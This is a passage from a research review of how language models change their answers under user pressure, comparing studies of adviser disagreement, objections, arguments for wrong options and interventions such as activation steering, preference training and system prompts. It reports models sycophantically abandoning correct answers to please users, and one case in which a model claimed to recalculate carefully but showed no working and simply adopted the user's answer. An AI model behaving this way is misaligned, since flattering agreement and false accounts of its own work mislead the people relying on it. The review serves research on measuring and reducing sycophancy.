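The main experiment used Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. After the model answered, a second prompt introduced a fictitious adviser, described as another language model with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The prompt also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma's first answer could be hidden this way because a language model has no memory of an answer that the prompt leaves out, whereas a person would remember it.

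Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by the token probability of the option letter, after temperature scaling. They compared the final confidence in the first answer with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. If the first confidence is p and a disagreeing adviser is right with probability s, the ideal final confidence is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s)

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The ideal confidence is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%, so Gemma should become less sure but keep its answer. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma's updates after disagreement were on average 2.58 times the ideal size. An update that large would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Its updates after agreement were close to ideal, at 1.10 times the ideal size.

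Under the same formula, the ideal final confidence falls below 50% exactly when p is less than s, so an ideal observer switches to the adviser's answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right. Gemma's switching points were much higher than the ideal observer's.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
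| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, Gemma gave up answers it was 70% confident in, even though the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance with two options.

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect on Gemma, making it too confident. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence ended up 21 points above the ideal although it had learned nothing new. When an adviser disagreed, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Its final confidence was then 30 points too low if the answer was hidden. If the answer was visible, the two biases partly cancelled out, and its confidence was 9 points too high.

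| Model | Changed after disagreement, answer hidden | Changed after disagreement, answer visible | Size of update after disagreement, relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measurable |

The balance depends on the model. GPT-4o almost never changed its answer when the answer was visible and there was no advice, but keeping the answer visible did little to prevent a change when an adviser disagreed.

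On a trivial task, choosing which of two numbers is even, Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that researchers planted as its own, compared with 8.8% of its real answers, so it wasn't simply copying the visible answer. But seeing the first answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it when the prompt said that the answer came from another model. Gemma then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the first answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a matching result in six open models, which gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical ones from a user.

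These models are from 2024 and 2025, and they were shown the adviser's accuracy figure, which real users rarely provide.

### Stating the opposite, or only objecting

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested the effect of things users actually say on 11 commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. (Sycophancy is agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.) They ran about 760,000 replays, each containing a question, the model's committed answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control removed only the user's line. The effect of a line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it, which excludes changes that come from asking twice.

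Most of the questions were short moral stories, 240 in all. In one, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. The model had to call the action "wrong" or "acceptable". Some user lines stated the opposite verdict with varying confidence, for example "I'm certain this was wrong." Others objected without stating a verdict, from "Are you sure?" to "I'm certain your answer is not right."

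Models that moved a lot under one opposing verdict, such as "I think this was wrong", tended to move a lot under the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The same was true of objections, such as "I don't think your answer is right", where the correlation was 0.88. But the correlation between an opposing verdict and an objection averaged −0.01, so how much a model moves under one barely predicts how much it moves under the other.

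| Model | Effect of a fairly confident opposite verdict | Effect of "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

When only two verdicts are possible, denying one amounts to asserting the other, so both lines carry the same information about the user's view. The models must therefore be responding to the wording. One plausible reason is that a stated verdict gives the model a position to adopt, while an objection only prompts it to recheck its answer, and models may be trained to adopt positions and recheck answers to different degrees.

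Gupta and colleagues' own experiments give this some support. In three small open models, adding a named answer to the same objection raised the share of replies that matched that answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With four options, part of this increase is to be expected, because a model that drops its answer without being given another may choose any of the other three. Huang and Zhang caution that their two groups of lines differ both in stated confidence and in whether they name a verdict, so they can't tell which difference matters.

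The separation shrinks when the final question is the yes-or-no question "was the action wrong?" The correlation between the two groups rises to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on the analysis. But pressure also makes models say "no" more often, whichever way the question is phrased, and this bias inflates the higher figure.

### Close calls

To measure how settled each verdict was, Huang and Zhang had the models judge each story 21 times before challenging them. They counted a verdict as close to the model's boundary if at least four of the 21 answers disagreed with it. The effect of a fairly confident opposite verdict was 39.7 points larger on these stories than on stories where all 21 answers agreed, and the effect of the mild objection was 36.5 points larger.

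The logistic function makes this unsurprising, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 100%. If a message lowers the log-odds of keeping an answer by 2, a 60% probability of keeping it falls to 17%, while a 99% probability falls only to 93%.

Opposing verdicts also moved settled answers. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten closest calls and by 17.5 points on stories where it had been unanimous. Because most stories were in the unanimous group, that group produced about half of the total effect in the three models that opposing verdicts moved most. Since close calls moved more, a benchmark of easy questions will understate how much a model's answers shift when a user asks about something hard.

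A model that changes its answer under pressure may also be returning to its usual view, even though in a single chat it would look like it was giving in to the user. When models had committed to an answer they rarely give, nine of ten went back to their usual verdict more often under pressure, by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points.

### Recalculating or giving in

Moral stories have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models a calculation. Two counters start at fixed values and change by simple rules each round, and the task is to work out whether the first counter ends above or below a given number.

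In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through 54 rounds and concluded that the counter was 93, below the threshold of 93.5. The true value was 87, so the model was right that the counter was below the threshold. When the user was fairly confident that the answer was "larger", the model said it was recalculating carefully, but it wrote out none of the intermediate rounds, gave the value as 94 and changed its answer to "larger".

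This was typical of Haiku. Under that line, 98% of its replies without visible working switched sides. After allowing for the control, it gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead gave up wrong answers 51.1 points more often than right ones, and it mostly did so by recalculating. The share of its replies with visible numerical work rose from 15% in the control to at least 70% under most of the polite challenges. Of those replies, 85% to 94% ended on the correct side.

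Even Haiku's tendency depended on the wording. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", it gave up wrong answers 17.5 percentage points more often than right ones.

Written working makes a model less likely to change its answer under pressure, whether or not the working is correct. When Sonnet 4.6's committed answer was replaced with a full, correct derivation, pressure raised the rate at which it abandoned the answer by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the text gave just the final value and verdict. Sonnet corrected a derivation with one planted error in 57% of replies to a mild objection and 38% of replies to "Are you sure?". Those rates were 29 and 41 points lower, respectively, than when the text gave only the wrong value. On new versions of the calculation, the effect in Sonnet remained statistically clear for faulty derivations but not for correct ones.

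Some of the strongest models were barely affected. Claude Opus 5 showed almost no effect on the moral stories, and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays. The calculation test was uninformative for Opus 5 because it was too easy, and Astra wasn't given it, so these results don't show whether either model would have corrected a mistake.

### Arguments for a wrong option

An objection backed by reasons is harder to dismiss. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments, one to ten sentences long, for wrong options on general exam questions. Each model answered the same questions in a fresh session, and when it was right, it read one of its own arguments and answered again. The prompt introduced the argument with no mention that anyone disagreed. A second version added that the model itself had produced the reasoning in an earlier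 session.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, anonymous argument | Right answers abandoned, argument presented as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Nikeghbal and colleagues call the seven models they tested frontier models, but one is a Llama with only 8 billion parameters, and they ran all seven with reasoning switched off. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

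On average, the length of the argument had little effect on the flip rate, which varied much more by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. A model can check a sum, but a plausible argument for the wrong side of a moral question is hard to refute, and the answer key may be debatable.

Presenting the argument as the model's own raised the flip rate in every model, by 7.1 points on average. In the change-of-mind study, models were more likely to stick to an answer when it was labelled as their own. Both results are consistent with models giving extra weight to text labelled as theirs, whether it is a first answer or an argument against that answer.

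Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only answers that were right at first, so a low flip rate in their table could mean either that a model recognizes bad arguments or that it ignores all arguments. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, using simulated peers instead of arguments. Unanimously wrong peers increased harmful changes much more than unanimously right peers increased helpful ones.

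### When the evidence is on the table

Pressure affects models even when they have good evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence for the right answer along with a confident wrong claim. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for a Nemotron model and 12.6 points for gpt-oss.

When the user insisted on a wrong answer, gpt-oss failed on 67 of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without that claim. It adopted the user's answer on 19, abstained on 34, gave a different wrong answer on 12 and gave no single answer on two. A test that counts only agreement with the user would miss over two-thirds of these failures.

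Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, use signal detection theory to separate good judgement from mere willingness to change. Let H be the share of cases in which a model concedes when the user is right, and F the share in which it concedes when the user is wrong. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Higher sensitivity means that the model distinguishes better between good and bad challenges. Higher bias means that it is more reluctant to concede to either.

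Lee's exam results show why both sensitivity and bias are useful, if we treat corrections as H and abandoned right answers as F. Qwen3-4B and OLMo 2 7B have the same bias against changing an answer, 0.64, but Qwen's sensitivity is 0.93 and OLMo's is 0.43.

Of the seven models Basta and colleagues tested, only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro discriminated well. Citing a source that the model couldn't check made five of the seven more likely to concede and four worse at discriminating, while more forceful wording had little further effect. Conceding on facts didn't predict conceding on actions. As customer-support agents, five models, including some that readily abandoned correct answers, never changed an account for an unverified user.

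Readiness to revise therefore involves several tendencies, and a setting can strengthen some while weakening others. A setting that made a model rely more on its own earlier text would probably help it withstand "Are you sure?", but could also make it easier to sway with an argument presented as its own and slower to correct an error in a derivation. An experiment with only one kind of challenge would show a gain or a loss depending on which kind it used.

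## Steering and prompting a model to revise more or less

Activation steering can make a model agree less with its users, even with a vector built for another purpose. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took three vectors from a public library of roles. Each is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays a role, such as Skeptic, and when it acts as its default assistant. They compared these with a vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy, using about 2,000 pairs of agreeing and honest answers.

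The test used 300 questions about philosophical views. In each one, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. The main measure was the log-odds of the matching answer over the other one. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the matching answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. The table shows how much each vector shifted the two models.

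| Vector | Gemma, log-odds | Gemma, agreement | Qwen, log-odds | Qwen, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built against sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

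The role vectors had on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. When counting changed answers instead, they had 103% of its effect in Gemma and 62% in Qwen, because the Judge vector moved Qwen's log-odds a long way but changed few of its answers.

Random vectors also lowered Qwen's log-odds, by 0.76 on average. Their effects varied widely, so the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. Some of the role vectors' effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The gap was clearer in Gemma, at 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations.

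A role's name is also a poor guide to what its vector does. Kelkar and colleagues reduced Gemma's agreement with users by adding vectors for Scientist and Contrarian, but in Qwen they had to subtract the vectors for those roles to get the same effect.

A model that agrees less might start denying facts, so the paper also tested Qwen on eight true and eight false statements. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen gave the right fact in all 16 cases. With Devil's Advocate, three replies were unclear. But the unsteered model also got all 16 right, so the test had no sycophancy for steering to remove. The sample is also very small, since a model that got 17% of such statements wrong would still have about a one in 20 chance of a perfect score.

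The basic effect extends beyond these two models. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports less sycophancy after steering in all 30 configurations it tested. But steering may hide some agreement rather than remove it. In *Beacon* (2025), steering raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 67% to 76% on a small set of questions, but the share of its errors that were hedged agreement rose from 27% to 64%.

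### Less agreement with everything

None of these tests shows whether the model became better at choosing when to agree. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this by having a user state each side of a topic in separate conversations, for example that the Earth is flat and that it is round. It used Llama-3-8B, prompted to act as a friend having a casual chat.

On seven topics, the model mostly agreed with whichever side it was given, and average agreement was 93%. For example, it agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats.

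Buchan averaged the model's activations before it agreed and before it disagreed, subtracted the first average from the second, and added the difference during generation. On matters of taste, such as cats and dogs, agreement fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other. It also fell by 20% for true statements, including that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism. A test with only false statements would not have shown this drop, because the model almost never agreed with those even without steering.

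Among statements with similar starting rates of agreement, the vector reduced agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on true facts. Because the starting rates were similar, Buchan concludes that the vector did not push the model uniformly towards disagreement.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because with 20 trials per statement, true agreement rates of 95% and 99.99% can both produce 20 out of 20. An intervention that lowers the log-odds of agreement by 5 would reduce the first rate to 11% but the second only to 99%. The model's agreement with the facts may have started higher, so it would have needed a larger drop before the answer changed.

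Lee extended this kind of test to self-correction and found that the size of the trade-off depends on how long the model's reply can be. This fits Lee's earlier result that a short reply limit prevents most corrections.

### Steering a few attention heads

The effect of steering depends on where in the model it is applied. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked the models questions about common misconceptions, then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes on examples of yielding and holding firm, and took the steering directions from those probes.

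Researchers tried steering the residual stream (the running total of activations that each layer adds to), the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), and individual attention heads. A probe on Gemma's residual stream distinguished the two kinds of example with 99.6% accuracy, but steering there hardly reduced yielding. Steering several feed-forward layers at once could produce incoherent text. Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers worked better.

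The table compares this with a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not agree blindly with the user. The share of wrong answers corrected can be calculated from the other three figures in each row.

| Model and method | First answers right | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Second answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 52.4% | 40.7% | 24% | 42.6% |
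| Gemma, system prompt | 62.8% | 40.7% | 29% | 48.1% |
| Gemma, steered heads | 54.8% | 34.4% | 39% | 53.6% |
| Llama, unchanged | 51.8% | 51.7% | 25% | 37.2% |
| Llama, system prompt | 58.5% | 37.5% | 28% | 48.2% |
| Llama, steered heads | 51.2% | 25.0% | 22% | 49.3% |

Steering halved the share of right answers that Llama abandoned and barely changed the share of wrong answers it corrected, which is close to what a developer would want. Gemma's improvement came mostly from correcting more wrong answers. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, on which Gemma would have abandoned 35 right answers without steering and 31 with it, a drop that could easily be chance.

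The system prompt improved the first answers, while head steering hardly improved them. After the challenge, Llama gave almost the same number of right answers with either method. On two other sets of questions, the prompt worked about as well as steering for Llama on one and slightly worse on the other. It didn't help Gemma on either set.

The selected heads attended mostly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apology. Steering didn't always remove the apology. In one example, Gemma still generated "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and then repeated its original, correct answer.

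The follow-up in this test objected to the model's answer without offering evidence, so the test can't show whether a steered model still responds to evidence. The corrections came from the model's own second attempt.

### Yielding and updating measured together

The two-turn test of Ma and colleagues measures both unsupported yielding and rational updating. Before any intervention, the four models' average rates of unsupported yielding ranged from 17.1% in Qwen3-8B to 73.6% in Llama-3.2-3B, while their rates of rational updating ranged only from 53.7% to 64.1%.

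Ma and colleagues first tried training models with direct preference optimization, using examples of holding firm under pressure, examples of updating on evidence, or both. Some results for Llama-3.1-8B show that the outcome depended a lot on the questions.

| Training examples | Questions | Yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating when the user states the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding firm | Fact verification | −32.9 points | −53.7 points | −48.9 points |
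| Holding firm | PopQA | −41.9 points | +9.6 points | +11.3 points |
| Updating | Mathematics | +11.7 points | +15.0 points | −3.0 points |
| Both | Fact verification | −26.4 points | +0.9 points | +9.7 points |
| Both | Mathematics | +11.1 points | +7.3 points | −0.2 points |

On fact verification, training the model to hold firm made it ignore evidence. The same kind of training improved all three measures on PopQA, so the trade-off between holding firm and updating is common but not inevitable. Across all four models, this training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but it made updating worse in nine of those 12. When the training included examples of both holding firm and updating, seven of the 16 combinations still had a trade-off. These counts include very small losses.

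All four failures were in Qwen3-8B, which yielded least at the start. Training it to resist pressure made it yield more on every dataset.

### Why a push against one behaviour can suppress both

Ma and colleagues then computed two steering directions. The yielding direction is the average change in activations when the model receives a message pressuring it, and the updating direction is the average change when it receives a note with evidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all models and datasets.

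As a two-dimensional example, suppose a model yields more readily the further its activation lies along v_y = (1, 0), and updates more readily the further it lies along v_u = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

To reduce yielding, the researcher subtracts v_y, which changes the activation by (−1, 0). This lowers the activation's position along v_y by 1. It also lowers its position along v_u, the updating direction, by 0.6, although the researcher intended to change only yielding.

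Orthogonalising removes the shared part first:

v_y − 0.6 × v_u = (0.64, −0.48)

Rescaled to a length of 1, this vector is (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting it changes the activation by (−0.8, 0.6), which lowers the position along v_y by 0.8 and changes the position along v_u by −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The push keeps 80% of its effect on yielding and does not affect updating. If the cosine similarity between v_y and v_u were 0.84, the push would keep only 54% of its effect on yielding.

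In practice, orthogonalising the steering gave only a small gain. Ma and colleagues tried 36 combinations of model, location and objective on TruthfulQA. They called a combination selective if both measures of updating rose and yielding didn't. Ordinary steering was selective in five combinations and orthogonalised steering in ten.

| Model | Selective settings, ordinary → orthogonalised | Best setting | Yielding | Updating on a note |
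|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 → 1 | Heads, orthogonalised | −9.4 points | +4.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 → 3 | Whole layer, orthogonalised | −4.4 points | +1.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3 → 5 | Heads, ordinary | −10.3 points | +6.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 → 1 | Feed-forward layers, orthogonalised | 0.0 points | +1.3 points |

The test set had only 120 questions, so a gain of 1.3 points is one answer. Ten of the 36 settings counted as selective, which is weak evidence that orthogonalising works. About four or five would count as selective by chance if the three measures rose or fell at random, and about nine would if the two measures of updating always moved together.

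The cosine similarities are also hard to interpret. Both directions compare activations with and without a follow-up message, so they share any effect common to all follow-up messages. They also average over all the questions in each group, including those where the model kept its answer. A third direction, computed from a neutral follow-up, would show how much of the similarity is related to changing an answer.

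Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested more directly whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of the model. They found 1,000 weights in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that supported yielding to users, and set them to zero. They used no examples of reliable sources to choose the weights. Zeroing weights changes the model itself, so it isn't an inference-time setting, but it shows what else depends on those weights.

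Both models became less responsive to reliable sources as well. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source named the correct answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.14 before the change and 2.86 after it. When Llama was right and a user named a wrong answer, the log-odds of the wrong answer rose by 5.59 before the change and 3.63 after it. The change therefore weakened useful updating more than harmful yielding in Llama, but in Qwen2.5-7B it reduced useful updating by about a quarter and harmful yielding by about two-fifths.

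The models' scores on general tasks stayed close to normal, and zeroing random weights of similar size had little effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

### A direction that failed cross-validation

Some reports of a "sycophancy direction" may come from fitting noise. Aamir and Adil, in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. After a right answer to a trivia question, four kinds of objection made the models switch to a wrong answer 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. The same objections led them from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. (There are many wrong answers to switch to and only one right one, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.)

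The most effective objection differed between the models. "Are you sure?" changed 49.7% of Qwen's right answers, and a message saying the answer was upsetting changed 37.7%. For Llama, the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%.

They then took the activations from just before the second reply and computed the average difference between cases where the model switched and cases where it held firm on the same question. In a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen, the resulting direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81.

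But each activation contained 1,536 numbers. With only 52 replies, any two groups will differ in many of those numbers by chance, and a direction built from the differences will separate the same 52 replies quite well. To check for this, Aamir and Adil left out one question at a time, built the direction from the others and tested it on the omitted question. The AUROC in the pilot fell to 0.53, about what guessing would give.

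With the full data, the best cross-validated AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, both below the 0.70 set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The procedure was also repeated with shuffled labels to measure what it would find by chance. Qwen's result was barely above the resulting cut-off of 0.574, and Llama's was below its cut-off of 0.581. The same procedure detected whether a prompt contained any objection with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models, so it does find a direction when a strong one exists.

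This null result covers one kind of direction, at one token position, in two very small models. It leaves open whether larger models have such a direction, whether attention heads contain it, and whether a more complicated pattern predicts switching. Aamir and Adil planned to intervene on the direction only if it passed the test, so they never tried to change the models' behaviour.

Steering may still work in these models, because steering along a direction can change behaviour even if natural variation along that direction doesn't predict that behaviour. The Skeptic vector, for instance, came from role-play rather than from examples of yielding.

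The result is a reason to distrust a direction that researchers have tested only on the data they used to build it. It may also help explain why the residual-stream probe in Gemma reached 99.6% accuracy. That probe's examples seem to have included the model's second reply, so the probe could have detected an apology the model had already written. Aamir and Adil, by contrast, were trying to predict the reply before the model wrote it.

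### Prompts against yielding

Sometimes the simplest fix is to remove an instruction that encourages agreement. When Buchan replaced the casual-friend prompt with a neutral one, Llama-3-8B's agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%. A prompt that asked for an expert's honest assessment lowered it to 2%. With the neutral prompt, the model still agreed with true statements 100% of the time. Changing the prompt thus reduced sycophancy much more selectively than steering did, although the original prompt had caused most of the problem.

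Under the neutral prompt, steering at half the strength of the main experiment cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. A steering vector tested with one system prompt may therefore have different side effects with another.

Shapira and colleagues tested two system prompts to reduce sycophancy. In the gentler one, they asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. In the firmer one, they told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back". They tried both on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two small open models.

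Researchers compared how often a model adopted an answer from the user with how often it adopted one from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was correct.

Both prompts mention only the user, yet the models also followed the trustworthy source less often. The drops in following the user and the source had a correlation of 0.87 in the four commercial models and 0.90 in the open models, where the calculation also included steering. Some of this resistance was harmless, because the trustworthy source was wrong on the other half of the questions. But a model can't identify those questions in advance, so it would also reject some textbook corrections that a user wants it to accept.

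The unprompted models differed in the same way. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the source 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. A test that measured only how often a model yields to the user would make Opus look far better than Sonnet.

A prompt that only removes the social pressure is unlikely to help. When Shapira and colleagues told the commercial models that a private grader would see the answer but the user would not, the user's false claim had about the same effect.

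Another possible side effect is that the model starts to doubt right answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added an instruction against sycophancy to prompts in which the user held a false belief. The rate of shifts from right to wrong answers fell by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning off, the instruction turned right answers into uncertain ones at rates of 21.8% for DeepSeek and 20.9% for Doubao. This happened less often with reasoning on in all three models tested.

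*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with the user suggesting the correct answer while admitting to being unsure. With step-by-step reasoning, LLaMA 2 accepted 75.2% of these corrections, the highest rate of any method, but it resisted false suggestions poorly. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7%. Because the user gave no evidence, a high acceptance rate partly measures the same willingness to follow users that leads models to give in to unsupported suggestions.

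### Prompting against steering

Shapira and colleagues also compared their two prompts with a steering vector in the open models. The first two rows for each model show how often it gave in to the user (lower is better), and the other two show its accuracy on ordinary questions with no pressure.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Gentle prompt | Firm prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, user objects after the answer | 84.7% | 25.1% | 46.7% | 83.2% |
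| Llama-3.1-8B, user gives a reason | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general exams | 57.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 62.4% | 37.2% | 53.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user objects after the answer | 38.1% | 31.9% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user gives a reason | 72.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general exams | 67.9% | 57.7% | 52.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 39.6% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 36.2% |

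Shapira and colleagues found that prompting was far better than steering at stopping Llama from yielding to an objection. In Qwen, the differences were small, and steering reduced accuracy the least. Genadi and colleagues had found that steering worked better than a prompt. The results most likely differ because the two studies steered differently. Shapira and colleagues added one vector at one layer, only at the last token before the answer, while Genadi and colleagues steered selected attention heads.

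The gentle prompt reduced yielding in Llama, but it also lowered accuracy on trivia by 25 percentage points. The model may not have lost knowledge, since its score on a harder set of exam questions stayed about the same (46.4% before and 47.5% after). A prompt about scrutinising the user's claims may instead lead a small model to comment on a question when it should just answer it. A developer who measured only yielding would choose this prompt and miss the drop in accuracy.

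Neither method had much effect when the user gave a reason. The largest reduction in either model was about 10 percentage points. The reasons in this test contained no information. In one, the user said that the relevant principle pointed to another option but didn't name the principle. A user could therefore undo most of the gentle prompt's protection in Llama by making a bare objection sound like an argument.
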